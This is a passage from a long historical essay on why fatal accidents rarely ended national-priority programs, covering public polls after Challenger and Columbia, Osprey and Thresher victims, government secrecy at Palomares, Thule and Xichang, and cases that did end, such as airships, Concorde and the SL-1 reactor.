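Support was highest just after the accidents. This could mean that people forgave NASA, or that stopping might have felt like abandoning the seven dead astronauts mentioned in the question. The wording clearly mattered. In early February 2003, 73 percent wanted human missions as well as unmanned ones, but a week later only 52 percent chose human missions when they had to pick one. The poll taken the day after Columbia broke up surveyed only 462 people and had a margin of error of five points.

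Public support for the shuttle did not depend on confidence that NASA had made it safe. In both March 1986 and February 2003, only 38 percent had a great deal of confidence that NASA could prevent another such accident. By June 2005 that had fallen to 20 percent, but 74 percent still wanted the program to continue. In a CNN–Time poll just after Columbia, 71 percent said the shuttle was worth the risk to the astronauts, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Polls suggest public remains enthusiastic about shuttle program* (2003). This is the best evidence for the third premise, although nobody asked the same people about a program that endangered bystanders.

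Support was also conditional. In a Zogby poll that summer, 54 percent said the shuttle should not resume flying until the country had redefined the future of its space program. Opinion also varied with income. Of people earning less than $15,000 a year, 28 percent wanted to end human spaceflight, compared with 11 percent of those earning more than $75,000, according to The Space Review.

The 1960s are a bigger problem for the fourth premise. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, uses polls from throughout the decade to show that most Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except around the first Moon landing, when 53 percent did. More than half favored paying for human trips to the Moon only once, in October 1965. A poll in July 1967, six months after the fire, found no such majority. Apollo recovered anyway, so its recovery can't have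 required public approval. Launius concludes that leaders pursued Apollo for political reasons while the public mostly went along with it.

### A teacher aboard Challenger

NASA chose Christa McAuliffe because she was not an astronaut. According to Education Week (1986), the agency saw flying civilians as one way to build public support for the shuttle, and a task force recommended choosing "professional communicators" after studying the idea for a year and a half. McAuliffe was to be the first "ordinary person" in space, according to *Shocked Nation Mourns the Loss of McAuliffe* (Reeves, 1986).

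McAuliffe volunteered for the flight, competing with thousands of other teachers, but it is less clear what she had agreed to. A teacher with a few months of training could not judge the condition of a booster rocket, but nobody had told the professional astronauts on the crew about the engineers' objections to launching in the cold either. According to the Concord Monitor, NASA began sending a representative of its astronauts to meetings across the agency to keep them informed only after the accident. All seven crew members had accepted that spaceflight was dangerous without knowing the particular risk of that launch.

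Most Americans still supported flying civilians on the shuttle after McAuliffe's death, which suggests that public tolerance was not limited to the deaths of professionals. An ABC News poll taken within days found 72 percent in favor (Los Angeles Times, *Space Program Still Popular, Poll Finds*, 1986), and by March the figure was 69 percent (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). In an Associated Press poll in July 2003, support had fallen to 56 percent, with 38 percent opposed (Southeast Missourian 2003). Many people were apparently willing to take the risk themselves. In March 1986, 38 percent of Americans told Gallup that they would like to fly on the shuttle.

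McAuliffe's death probably made the grief worse. Her presence heightened the accident's impact on children, according to NZPA's *American children remain fans of space projects*, which reported a New York Times–CBS News poll. Among adults, 63 percent said they were deeply upset by Challenger, compared with 58 percent in Gallup's poll and 46 percent in another after Columbia. Surprise may explain some of the difference, since 71 percent in 2003 said they had expected another such accident sooner or later. Yet support for continuing the shuttle was almost the same both times, so grief seems to have had little effect on people's view of the program.

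NASA and some lawmakers were more cautious than the public. Reagan promised "more civilians, more teachers in space", and Mary Hatwood Futrell, the president of the largest teachers' union, hoped NASA would send another teacher in McAuliffe's memory. But several lawmakers doubted that civilians should fly at all (Education Week). NASA shelved the plan, and 21 years passed before another teacher, McAuliffe's backup Barbara Morgan, reached orbit (O'Hare), by then as a professional astronaut.

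Whether people consented to the risk may help determine which parts of a program survive. NASA kept flying the shuttle but stopped flying passengers for publicity, the practice that was hardest to justify by the passenger's own choice. That may have been the right decision, whatever the polls said, because publicity is a poor reason to risk a teacher's life.

### Marines, technicians and orders

The Osprey that crashed at Marana, Arizona, in April 2000 carried four crew members and 15 passengers, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2000). The dead included Major John Brow, a 39-year-old pilot, and several young infantrymen, among them Private First Class Gabriel Clevenger, a 21-year-old machine gunner (Marine Corps News' *MV-22 Aircraft Mishap Claims Lives of 19 Marines* (2000)).

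All of them had joined a volunteer force, but enlisting is an unusual kind of consent. A recruit accepts danger in general and agrees in advance to obey orders he hasn't yet received. Once enlisted, a machine gunner can't lawfully refuse a flight because he has doubts about the aircraft.

The Osprey's stand-down was far longer after the December crash than after the Marana crash, although the December crash killed fewer people. It killed only the four crew members, who had more choice about being aboard than the Marana victims did. But it involved mechanical failures and was followed by a maintenance scandal, so it was a much worse sign about the aircraft. That difference explains the two stand-downs better than the victims' consent does.

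Even experts can accept a risk without the information they need to judge it. *Families balance grief with Osprey pilots' love for the aircraft* (Copp, 2024) reports that Major Jeff Hoernemann, an Air Force pilot who had flown Ospreys for more than a decade, defended the aircraft online after accidents under the name "UR_WRONG_ABOUT_V22". He was one of the eight airmen who died in the Osprey crash off Japan in November 2023. Few people can have accepted the risk more knowingly, but the program office had not shared what it knew about the gearboxes, so he could not have weighed that danger properly.

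The 17 civilian technicians on Thresher are harder to classify. The sailors had joined the Navy and also volunteered for submarines. The Navy could not court-martial a technician for refusing a test dive, though refusing might have harmed his career. Some technicians had worked on the submarine and may have known it better than its crew did. But the shipyard had stopped testing pipe joints to save time, so nobody aboard could have known how many were bad. The Navy mourned all 129 dead together, and the civilian deaths don't seem to have made the program harder to continue.

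### Consent, profession or distance

Nobody in these cases fully consented to the danger that killed them, yet the programs continued. This counts against the idea that victims' informed consent protects a program, though the appearance of consent may be enough. Most people assume that someone in a uniform or a flight suit understood the risk.

Professionals also help a program continue after a fatal accident because people who have trained for years are usually willing to fly again. If every astronaut had refused to board the shuttle after Challenger, public support would not have put it back into orbit. Military programs depend less on crews' willingness because they can order people aboard.

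The public's distance from the danger, rather than from the victims, explains the most. Americans felt close to McAuliffe, and millions of children knew who she was, but her death didn't suggest that their own teachers were at risk. The people who fled the area around Three Mile Island had lost nobody, but they thought the danger might reach their children. China kept launching rockets after villagers who had not accepted any risk died near Xichang, but its control of the news makes that case hard to compare with the American ones.

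This explanation depends partly on luck. Columbia's debris fell across Texas and Louisiana without hurting anyone on the ground. If it had hit a school, the next day's polls might have been very different.

### What the families asked for

Two days after Columbia broke up, the crew's families said that space exploration must go on once NASA had found and corrected the cause. The Challenger families founded an education center in memory of the crew, and the widows of astronauts Michael Smith and Ronald McNair also sued Morton Thiokol. Gus Grissom had asked people to accept deaths as a risk of exploring space, but after he died in the Apollo 1 fire, his widow, Betty, sued North American Aviation over the way it had built the spacecraft and settled for $350,000.

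After the Marana crash, some relatives of the dead questioned the Osprey's safety, as Stone (2000) reported in *Marines put Osprey on hold*. By the following spring, some families of the 23 Marines who died that year were suing Bell and Boeing (CBS News). The Feres doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in 1950, generally prevents service members and their families from suing the government over injuries in the course of duty, so they can usually sue only the manufacturers.

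In May 2024 the families of four of the five Marines who died in an Osprey crash in California in June 2022 sued Bell, Boeing and Rolls-Royce. The Marine Corps had blamed the crash on a mechanical failure called hard clutch engagement and found that the crew could not have anticipated or prevented it. Amber Sax, whose husband John was one of the pilots, said the families did not want the Osprey removed from service, according to Axios' *Families of Marines killed in 2022 Osprey crash sue Bell, Boeing, Rolls-Royce* (2024). Families who attended a congressional hearing in June 2024 took the same position, according to ABC13's *Families of Marines killed in V-22 Osprey crash demand answers*.

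In their lawsuit, the families accuse the companies of failing to make "truthful statements to the government and to service members" about the aircraft's design, operation and safety (ABC13's *Families of Marines killed in 2022 Osprey crash file wrongful death lawsuit*). If that is true, the Marines agreed to fly an aircraft they believed was safer than it was.

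## Harm to the public and control of information: Palomares, Thule and Xichang

The families of the Osprey's crews could at least sue its manufacturers. A farmer under a bomber's route or a villager beside a launch site usually has no part in the program and may never learn what happened, because the government that caused the harm also holds most of the evidence.

The accidents in Spain in 1966, Greenland in 1968 and China in 1996 harmed or exposed bystanders, yet none ended the program involved. If public tolerance depended on the victims' consent, such accidents should have ended programs more often. One possible reason they did not is that officials kept the public from learning how serious the accidents were. The best test of that idea is a 1960 launch-pad explosion that the Soviet Union hid from its own people for more than 28 years. The explosion killed soldiers and missile engineers,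 so the case tests the effect of secrecy when the victims are not bystanders.

### Four hydrogen bombs over Palomares

After the Soviet Union launched its first satellites in 1957, American planners feared that missiles could destroy the Air Force's bombers on the ground. Strategic Air Command therefore kept some of its bombers in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs aboard, in an airborne alert operation called Chrome Dome.

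On 17 January 1966 a B-52 on one of these flights collided with its refueling tanker over southern Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. The bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell around the farming village of Palomares, three on land and one in the sea. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields, but there was no nuclear explosion.

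The design of the bombs made this kind of contamination more likely. In earlier weapons, crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until they armed the weapon. From the late 1950s designers sealed it inside, which kept the weapons always ready but meant that a crash could spread plutonium. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, dismissed the chance of an accidental detonation as a "negligible factor". No accidental nuclear explosion has happened so far, but the Joint Chiefs paid less attention to contamination.

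The Navy did not raise the fourth bomb from 2,850 feet of water until 7 April. A local fisherman had seen it come down and showed the searchers where to look. On land, American troops removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation and shipped it to the United States while Spanish officials watched, according to the Defense Department summary in *The Broken Arrow Project*.

The crash dropped wreckage on the village of Palomares, so the American and Spanish governments could not hide it and tried to control the details instead. By most accounts, American officials refused for about six weeks to confirm that a bomb was missing, although reporters could see the ships searching for it. In March the American ambassador and Spain's information minister swam nearby in front of cameras to show that the water was safe. Spain was a dictatorship with a censored press, and the villagers had few ways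 to demand more information.

Spain's government had more influence than its citizens. American aircraft stopped carrying nuclear weapons over Spain within weeks, but Chrome Dome continued on its other routes.

### Decades of claims

In February 1966 the American and Spanish nuclear agencies agreed to study the contamination and its effects on Palomares. Every year since, Spanish doctors have examined about 150 people who lived there at the time and measured the plutonium in their bodies, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Public Health Risk Assessment*. Few bystanders get follow-up this careful, but the agreement also left much of the evidence with two agencies that had an interest in nuclear technology.

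The 1966 clean-up left a lot of contaminated earth behind. In October 2015 Spain and the United States agreed to move about 50,000 cubic meters of it to the United States, according to *Palomares, Spain*, a page critical of nuclear weapons. Even at one ton per cubic meter, that is at least 35 times the weight the troops took away in 1966. El País reported in November 2018 that the Trump administration did not feel bound by the agreement.

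The American airmen who did the digging at Palomares and later sought compensation for illness needed an estimate of their radiation dose. The Air Force both held the measurements and made the estimates. In a January 2014 memorandum, it told the Department of Veterans Affairs that it would give a broad range of possible doses, with worst-case estimates based on samples from the site and from the men themselves. It was still studying the question in 2020, when it published Rademacher (2020), *Topical Issues for Assessment of Dose to Palomares Accident Recovery Workers*. In 2022 Congress passed the PACT Act, which lets veterans of the clean-ups at Palomares and Thule claim for certain cancers without proving a dose.

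None of these claims ever threatened the bombers. They came from individuals, years after anyone was deciding whether to keep flying.

### Thule and the end of airborne alert

On 21 January 1968 another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs caught fire near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, which belonged to Denmark. Six of the seven crew members parachuted to safety and one died. The bomber crashed on the sea ice near the base, and the conventional explosives in all four bombs exploded and scattered radioactive material across the ice. The Black Vault's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 Crash with 4 Hydrogen Bombs On Board* reports that after a long clean-up, the Americans and Danes still could not account for the secondary stage of one bomb, the part that supplies most of its explosive power.

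Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, and the crash came less than 48 hours before its parliamentary election. The American embassy warned Washington that officials must describe the bomber as "diverted" to Thule, not on a routine flight there. In fact the Air Force regularly sent bombers to circle Thule and watch an early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could see whether the Soviets had destroyed it. Nukestrat, a website on nuclear weapons policy, calls the "diverted" story a lie and traces more than 30 years of rumors in American–Danish relations to it. In 1995 Danes learned that their prime minister had tacitly agreed in 1957 to let the United States keep nuclear weapons in Greenland.

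Strategic Air Command stopped putting nuclear weapons on airborne alert flights the day after the Thule crash, according to a general's memo quoted on Kerry Collison's blog (2016). The accident clearly determined the timing, but a command that really needed these flights would hardly have given them up overnight, and by 1968 there were several reasons to end them.

One reason to end the flights was their cost. By the usual account, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had proposed ending them in 1966, which would have saved about $123 million a year, but the military chiefs objected and the two sides settled on a smaller operation. By then the United States also had hundreds of missiles in underground silos and more aboard its submarines, so it could strike back even if it lost every bomber on the ground. The war in Vietnam needed B-52s as well. The flights had also become a diplomatic problem,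 having embarrassed two friendly governments in two years.

Thule led to the end of airborne alert with nuclear weapons, and other existing weapons took over its job. The Air Force kept the B-52s and the hydrogen bombs, with armed bombers on ground alert until 1991, and the B-52 is still in service in 2026. Weapons designers also developed explosives that were less likely to go off in a crash.

### A rocket beside a village

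After the Challenger accident, NASA stopped carrying commercial satellites, and their owners had to find other rockets. China offered the satellite operator Intelsat a launch for a reported $56 million, about half the European price, according to Anatoly Zak's article *Disaster at Xichang* in Smithsonian magazine.

The satellite, Intelsat 708, was on the first Long March 3B, which lifted off from Xichang at 3:01 a.m. on 15 February 1996. The rocket began to tilt within two seconds. It flew almost level down the valley and hit a hillside by the main gate about 20 seconds later, just over a mile from the pad, with most of its propellant still aboard. Controllers could normally destroy a stray rocket, but they blocked that system for the first 15 seconds of a Xichang launch to protect the launch site, according to Chen Lan in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, so they had only about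 seven seconds in which to use it.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the failure that day in three sentences that did not mention casualties. Flight International reported that the state launch company then confirmed four deaths and 52 injuries, and later six deaths and 57 injuries. On 2 March Xinhua published the higher figures and said that the explosion had damaged more than 80 houses and that Xichang could resume normal work that month. Another Long March rocket had killed six people on the ground in January 1995.

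### How many died?

Many people outside China did not believe the official toll. In March 1996 Israeli television broadcast smuggled film of flattened houses along the road to the launch center, and Western estimates ranged from a few dozen deaths to 500, according to The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)*.

Bruce Campbell, an American safety specialist who was helping to prepare the satellite, made the most detailed case for a high death toll. On his way to a safer building that night, he saw "many dozens, if not hundreds" of people gathering at the main gate to watch the launch. Another American engineer wrote in his diary that the explosion had leveled every house for several hundred meters. Smithsonian magazine concluded that hundreds of villagers could easily have died.

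Campbell saw no bodies, however. When he cycled down the valley the next morning, soldiers and military vehicles were filling the area, and the Americans suspected they were there partly to remove the dead. Unnamed witnesses described trucks carrying covered remains, but Chinese witnesses say the trucks carried boxes of documents from a damaged office building. The crowd at the gate had gathered hours before the launch, so the authorities had time to move the people.

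Chen Lan checked the high death toll estimates against what is known about the villages. The launch center had been evacuating residents before launches since 1984. Mayelin, the largest village near the crash, probably had 500 to 1,000 residents in 1996 and grew to about 1,200 in 2007 and 1,600 in 2010, which is hard to reconcile with 500 deaths. But two visiting rocket engineers died after ignoring the evacuation, and some elderly villagers had always refused to leave. Chen Lan thinks the toll may have been higher than six but considers hundreds of deaths very unlikely.

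The population figures don't rule out a large death toll, because newcomers could have refilled a village. Chen Lan also argues that Chinese internet users would have revealed a large disaster within 17 years, but the state censors what they write. China in Space, a newsletter that strongly defends China's record, puts the toll in single digits in *Intelsat-708*, but it adds little because it relies on the same population figures.

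The American evidence is also incomplete, because the witnesses saw ruined houses and inferred the deaths. Campbell later found that the village beside the gate had vanished, but the authorities may have moved it, as they moved another nearby village after the crash. Because so many houses were destroyed and the evacuation was patchy, the real toll was probably somewhat above six, but hundreds of deaths seems unlikely.

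### The inquiry that cost China its customers

China could keep reporters away from Xichang, but it needed insurance to sell launches, and in March 1996 the insurers demanded that outsiders review the investigation. The launch company invited Wah Lim to lead a committee of Western engineers. Lim was an executive at Loral, the American company that had built the lost satellite. The committee met its Chinese counterparts in California and Beijing that spring.

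The Chinese had blamed a broken wire in the platform that tracks the rocket's orientation. The committee objected that this did not fully explain the flight data and suggested checking two other places. The Chinese eventually found a bad joint between gold and aluminum in one of them. The Defense Department later judged that the committee had very likely led them to it. Loral denied advising China on repairs, and The Space Review reports that the Chinese had narrowed the problem to four possible faults by late March, before the committee first met. Loral's staff sent the committee's report to China in May without an export license and before any American official had reviewed it.

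The program recovered quickly. An older type of Long March launched a commercial satellite in July 1996, and the 3B flew successfully in August 1997 with another satellite built by Loral.

In April 1998 the New York Times reported a criminal investigation into whether Loral and another satellite maker, Hughes, had helped China improve its nuclear missiles. Long March rockets and Chinese long-range missiles have closely related designs. Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for Congress, writes that Congress moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department back to the State Department in October 1998, and that the Clinton administration refused Hughes a license for a satellite project in 1999. Kan also reports that Loral settled its case for $20 million in 2002, and that Hughes and Boeing settled theirs for $32 million the next year.

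As of October 2003, China had not launched a commercial satellite since 2000. The crash was only one cause, because separate American sanctions over Chinese missile sales had blocked satellite exports since 2001. The United States relaxed its satellite export rules in 2014, but not for China.

China's rockets kept flying but lost most of their American business, mainly because American politicians were angry about the help China received in explaining the accident at Xichang. The villagers' deaths there had almost nothing to do with the loss.

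### A marshal's plane crash

Soviet secrecy was far more complete. In October 1960 Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch the first R-16, a new intercontinental missile, before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the fueled missile leaked at the test range that is now Baikonur, in Kazakhstan. An electrical fault also burst seals that kept propellant out of the engine lines, so the missile could not stand fueled for more than two days. The general in charge of the range later said that his team had proposed draining it and that the managers had refused.

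On the evening of 24 October, about 250 people were around the missile, and Nedelin was sitting within 20 meters of it. A technician reset a switch, and the second stage's engine lit and burned through the full fuel tank below. Official records eventually listed 92 dead, including Nedelin, though estimates range from 60 to 150.

The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to tell the same story. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the inquiry, said that everyone guilty had already been punished. His commission wanted testing to resume in November, but the R-16 first flew in February 1961, just over three months after the explosion, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*. The missile entered service in November 1961, and the Soviet Union had deployed 202 by 1965.

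Foreigners soon learned of the explosion. In December 1960 an Italian news agency reported that a rocket explosion had killed 100 people, and the New York Times repeated the report. By 1965 the CIA believed it knew which missile had exploded, according to The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*. The official Soviet media published no account until April 1989, when one appeared in the magazine Ogonyok, the Los Angeles Times reported.

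The program's quick recovery may not have depended on secrecy. Secrecy kept outsiders from asking why a marshal and a crowd of engineers were standing beside a leaking missile, but the United States recovered from a similar loss without hiding it. In August 1965 a fire in an Arkansas silo killed 53 workers who were modifying the silo for the Titan II missile. Newspapers covered the fire, and the Titan II stayed in service until 1987.

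### What secrecy explains

| Accident | What officials first said | What came out later | What ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet R-16, 1960 | Nedelin died in a plane crash | A Soviet magazine described the explosion in 1989 | Nothing |
| Palomares, 1966 | For weeks, nothing about a missing bomb | Far more contaminated soil than the troops had removed | Nuclear flights over Spain |
| Thule, 1968 | The bomber had only diverted to Thule | Denmark's tacit consent to nuclear weapons in Greenland | Airborne alert with nuclear weapons |
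| Xichang, 1996 | A failed launch, with no word of casualties | Six deaths, two weeks later; the true toll is still in dispute | Most launches of American-built satellites |

The programs continued after all four accidents, even though three were international news within days. Secrecy may have helped the program continue after the fourth, the most secret of them. How the other three programs changed depended mostly on who could withhold something they needed. Spain controlled its airspace, insurers could refuse to cover the next satellite, and Congress could make export licenses harder to get.

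The people of Palomares and Mayelin could not withhold anything the programs needed. They were few and rural, and they could not vote out the governments that controlled the information. Their lack of power seems to explain the programs' survival better than secrecy does, although secrecy weakened them further by leaving them without proof.

American secrecy probably mattered most in the January 1961 accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, which few people understood at the time. A B-52 on airborne alert broke up, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through several of the steps needed to detonate it. The National Security Archive was still publishing new details in 2014. In 1977, 1980 and 1981 the Defense Department released accounts of its nuclear weapon accidents, which Reese compiled in *DoD nuclear mishaps*. The department has acknowledged 32 such accidents since 1950, according to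 the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016).

Airborne alert continued for seven years after the Goldsboro accident. The Air Force had fewer missiles to rely on in 1961 and might have kept the flights going even if the public had known how close the bomb came to detonating. But people in North Carolina, unlike those in Palomares, had two senators and could have made the flights much harder to defend.

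Secrecy can also hurt the government that relies on it. If Chen Lan is right, China's official death toll at Xichang was close to the truth, and letting foreign reporters into Mayelin in February 1996 would have done the government little harm. Because it kept them out, many people still believe that hundreds died there.

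## When fatal accidents did end programs: airships, Concorde and the SL-1 reactor

Large airships are the usual example of a technology ended by a disaster. The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people, and no airline has run a regular ocean service with airships since. Britain had already given up its airships after losing R101 in 1930, and the US Navy never replaced Akron and Macon, lost in 1933 and 1935. All three governments had backed airships for strategic reasons, so their airship programs are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that fatal accidents rarely end national-priority programs.

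In two other cases, the accident mattered less than the order of events suggests. Airlines retired the supersonic airliner Concorde three years after a crash near Paris, and the U.S. Army gave up its small nuclear reactors some years after an explosion at one of them, SL-1, killed three men.

### R101 and Britain's airships

In 1924 the British government decided to build two large airships to carry passengers and mail around the empire. The Air Ministry built R101 itself, and a private company built R100. According to the *Statement by the Prime Minister* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the plan cost £2.35 million and included a study of the weather on the route to India. In 1926 the air secretary, Samuel Hoare, said that having two designs meant "a purely accidental failure of one ship should not terminate the whole programme". Sixty years later, American officials made much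 the same case for using other rockets alongside the shuttle.

R101 left for India on the evening of 4 October 1930 and crashed near Beauvais, in northern France, a few hours later. The crash killed 48 of the 54 people aboard, including Lord Thomson, by then the air secretary, and nearly all of the government's leading airship experts. A court of inquiry under Sir John Simon concluded that the airship had lost gas and become too heavy to stay up.

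R101 had been short of lift from the start. Its designers had expected the gas to lift 150 tons and the structure and engines to weigh 90, which would have left 60 tons for fuel, crew, ballast and cargo. In fact the gas lifted 148 tons and the structure and engines weighed 113, which left 35 tons, and the first leg, to Egypt, needed 25 tons of fuel alone. The engineers therefore cut the airship in two and added another section.

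Simon told Parliament that lift was a problem for all airships. Lift grows with the cube of an airship's length but surface area grows only with the square, so designers who needed more lift kept asking for a bigger and more expensive ship. Wind was as serious a problem. R101 was supposed to cruise at 63 knots, and forecasters expected winds of 20 to 30 knots over France, but it met winds of about 50 knots. In 1925 an earlier British airship, R33, had broken away from its mooring mast, and the wind blew it backward over the North Sea for eight hours even with its engines running forward.

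By the May 1931 debate, nobody in government wanted to build another large airship. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald proposed to keep R100 for experiments, with a small trained staff, for at most £140,000 a year. A committee looking for savings preferred to scrap everything and spend about £20,000 a year to keep up with foreign work. MacDonald thought this would be a short-sighted saving because Britain would have to train everyone again if airships turned out to work. Hoare and Simon, who belonged to other parties, agreed with him.

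Seven months after the crash, the program had narrowed severely but still had support across Parliament. It ended because of the Depression. In the financial crisis that summer, another committee on public spending, under Sir George May, recommended scrapping R100, and the cabinet gave up airship development in August. The Spectator's *The End of the Airship* (1931) reported in November that the Air Ministry had sold R100 for scrap, though it had cost about £1 million and had flown to Canada and back. The magazine thought the country could not afford such speculative inventions in hard times.

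Few people outside the program lost much when it ended. The airship works at Cardington had employed 860 people before the crash and 380 by May, nearly all in one place, whereas the V-22 had subcontractors in 47 states.

The crash stopped the building of new airships, and what remained of the program, which cost £140,000 a year and carried nobody, was easy to cut. But planners had already concluded in 1930 that R100 and R101 would not pay on their intended routes, and wanted still larger ships. Without the crash, the May committee would have found much more spending to cut. I think the program would probably have ended within a few years anyway.

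### Akron, Macon and the Hindenburg

The US Navy wanted large airships to search the ocean for enemy fleets. They were rigid airships, with a metal frame around gas cells filled with helium, which does not burn. In 1925 one of them, Shenandoah, broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 people, but the Navy later ordered two more, Akron and Macon. Each was about 785 feet long and carried a few small airplanes that could take off from the airship and return to it in flight.

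Akron crashed in a storm off New Jersey on 4 April 1933, killing 73 people by the usual count. The dead included Rear Admiral William Moffett, who had built up naval aviation and was the airships' main champion. Congress set up a joint committee to investigate airship accidents and ask whether airships were useful at all, but the Navy put Macon into service that June, 11 weeks after the accident.

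The Navy airship Macon crashed in a storm off California on 12 February 1935, and all but two of its crew survived. Rough air over Texas had damaged the frame near its tail fins the year before. The Navy reinforced some of the structure but postponed work on the upper fin, which tore away in the storm. Continuing to fly with a known weakness is close to what Vaughan described at NASA.

The program survived the accident that killed 73 people but not the one that killed two. By 1935 the Navy had lost three of the four large airships it had put into service, and the fourth was no longer in active use. In 1936 an expert committee under the engineer William Durand recommended building more, but the Navy never did. It kept its blimps, which have no frame, and used more than a hundred of them to hunt submarines in the Second World War.

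Germany came closest to continuing its airship program after a disaster. The Zeppelin company had flown passengers across the Atlantic for years without killing any, and the Nazi government part-owned its airline and used the airships for propaganda. The Hindenburg burned because it was full of hydrogen. The company used hydrogen because the United States, almost the only source of helium, would not export any. After the disaster Congress allowed some helium exports, but Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, refused to release the gas in 1938, after Germany annexed Austria. The company finished a sister ship, filled it with hydrogen and flew it without paying passengers. The government scrapped it in 1940 and used the metal for warplanes.

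### Better airplanes

When Britain started its airship program in 1924, only airships could carry a useful load across an ocean. This advantage soon shrank. From 1929 Imperial Airways carried mail and passengers between London and Karachi in about a week by flying short stages and refueling on the way. Britain controlled or could use landing places along most of the route, so it did not need an aircraft that could fly to India with only one stop.

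The airship kept its advantage longer over the open ocean. But in 1935 the Navy ordered 60 Catalina flying boats, which could search far out to sea. Macon had cost about $2.5 million and an early Catalina cost roughly $100,000, so the Navy could buy about 25 for the price of one airship. It could also spread them over a wide area, and losing one in a storm would leave 24. In 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in flying boats that took about a day, while the Hindenburg had taken more than two.

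Far more people died in airplanes than in airships in these years, but each airplane crash destroyed one cheap machine out of hundreds, and the next model was usually better. An airship crash destroyed half a fleet or all of it, and killed many of the few people who knew how to build and fly one. MacDonald and Hoare both worried about losing this knowledge. Fleet size probably also explains part of the difference between airships and submarines, since the Navy had many submarines besides Thresher.

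Losing its experts doesn't always stop a program. The Soviet R-16 missile program recovered within months of an explosion that killed a marshal and many of its engineers. The Soviet Union wanted long-range missiles badly enough to find new engineers, while no one in Britain in 1931 had a comparable reason to replace the experts lost with R101.

Competition from airplanes better explains why the American and German airship programs ended than why the British one did. When the British cabinet gave up airships, Britain's only air service to India was a slow series of short flights, and no airline yet crossed the Atlantic.

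### Concorde

Concorde began as a national priority for Britain and France, which agreed by treaty in 1962 to develop a supersonic airliner. The treaty made it very difficult for either country to leave when costs rose. They built 20 aircraft, and 14 entered service with British Airways and Air France. But British Airways became a private company in 1987, and by 2000 the development money had long been spent and Concorde was a small luxury service that had to cover its costs.

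On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner. A tire burst, and a large piece of rubber hit the underside of the wing. The impact sent a pressure wave through the full fuel tank, which ruptured from the inside. The leaking fuel caught fire, two engines lost power, and the aircraft crashed into a hotel at Gonesse. All 109 people aboard died, along with four on the ground.

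Air France grounded its remaining aircraft at once. British Airways kept flying Concorde for three weeks, until regulators were about to withdraw the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Engineers then lined the vulnerable fuel tanks with Kevlar to slow any leak, protected the wiring near the wheels, and fitted a new Michelin tire designed to break into much smaller pieces. Commercial flights resumed on 7 November 2001, after a little over 15 months.

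Concorde returned to service at a bad time. British Airways had made its last big test flight, with its own staff as passengers, on 11 September 2001. Transatlantic business travel fell after that day's attacks, and in the following recession many companies stopped paying for the most expensive seats. Travellers who still flew in premium cabins had less reason to choose Concorde, because British Airways had begun putting beds in its ordinary business class in 2000. Concorde cut a seven-hour flight by about half, but it was cramped and passengers could not sleep on it.

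On 10 April 2003 Air France and British Airways announced that they would retire Concorde, blaming low demand and rising maintenance costs. Air France stopped flying it in May and British Airways in October. Airbus, which had inherited the manufacturer's responsibilities, had decided to stop supporting the aircraft. An airliner can't keep its certificate without someone to supply parts and engineering approval, and it made little sense to keep a special staff for a dozen aging aircraft. Air France had lost more customers than British Airways, and once it wanted to stop, British Airways would have had to pay nearly all of the fixed costs.

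The accident took away Concorde's passengers for more than a year, added the cost of repairs and spoiled its reputation for safety. Concorde had flown fewer than 100,000 times, so a single crash moved it from the best fatal accident record of any airliner to one of the worst. But the airlines would not have paid for new tanks and tires if they had thought the crash had ended Concorde's career. Concorde also had no successor, because work on a second supersonic airliner had stalled. The accident probably brought its retirement forward by some years, as Columbia's loss did for the shuttle, although the shuttle first had to finish building the space station.

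### One control rod

From 1953 the United States built a chain of radar stations across the Arctic to watch for Soviet bombers, and each needed regular shipments of diesel fuel. To reduce these shipments, the Army wanted a small reactor that aircraft could deliver in pieces, that soldiers could assemble in a few hours, and that would run for three years on one load of fuel. The prototype, SL-1, started up in Idaho in August 1958, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024). The Army also used it to train crews.

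A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons. With the rods fully in, too few neutrons are left to split more atoms, and the chain reaction dies out. Pulling the rods out lets the reaction grow. In SL-1, pulling out the central rod alone would start the reactor.

On the evening of 3 January 1961, three servicemen were preparing to restart SL-1 after the Christmas break. The day shift had disconnected the control rods from their motors. To reconnect them, a man had to lift each rod about three inches by hand, which was a safe distance. At 9:01 p.m. the central rod came up more than 26 inches. The reactor went *prompt critical*, meaning that the neutrons released instantly by each split atom were enough to sustain the reaction, so it grew too fast for anyone to stop.

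In about four milliseconds the heat turned the water around the fuel to steam. The steam drove the water above it against the lid at 160 feet per second, and the reactor vessel rose nine feet and hit the ceiling. Two of the men died instantly and the third about two hours later. The reaction had stopped itself, because it depended on slow neutrons and steam is worse than water at slowing them.

Engineers worked out the rod's position from scratches inside its guide tube, which the explosion had crushed around it. They also built a copy and asked men to lift the rod, which most did easily. Nobody has established why it came up so far. The rods had been sticking in the weeks before, so a man pulling hard on a jammed one might have lifted it too far when it came free. Someone might also have lifted it too far on purpose. Other crew members told investigators that of course they knew what removing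 the central rod would do, and that they had talked about yanking it out if the Russians ever reached their radar station.

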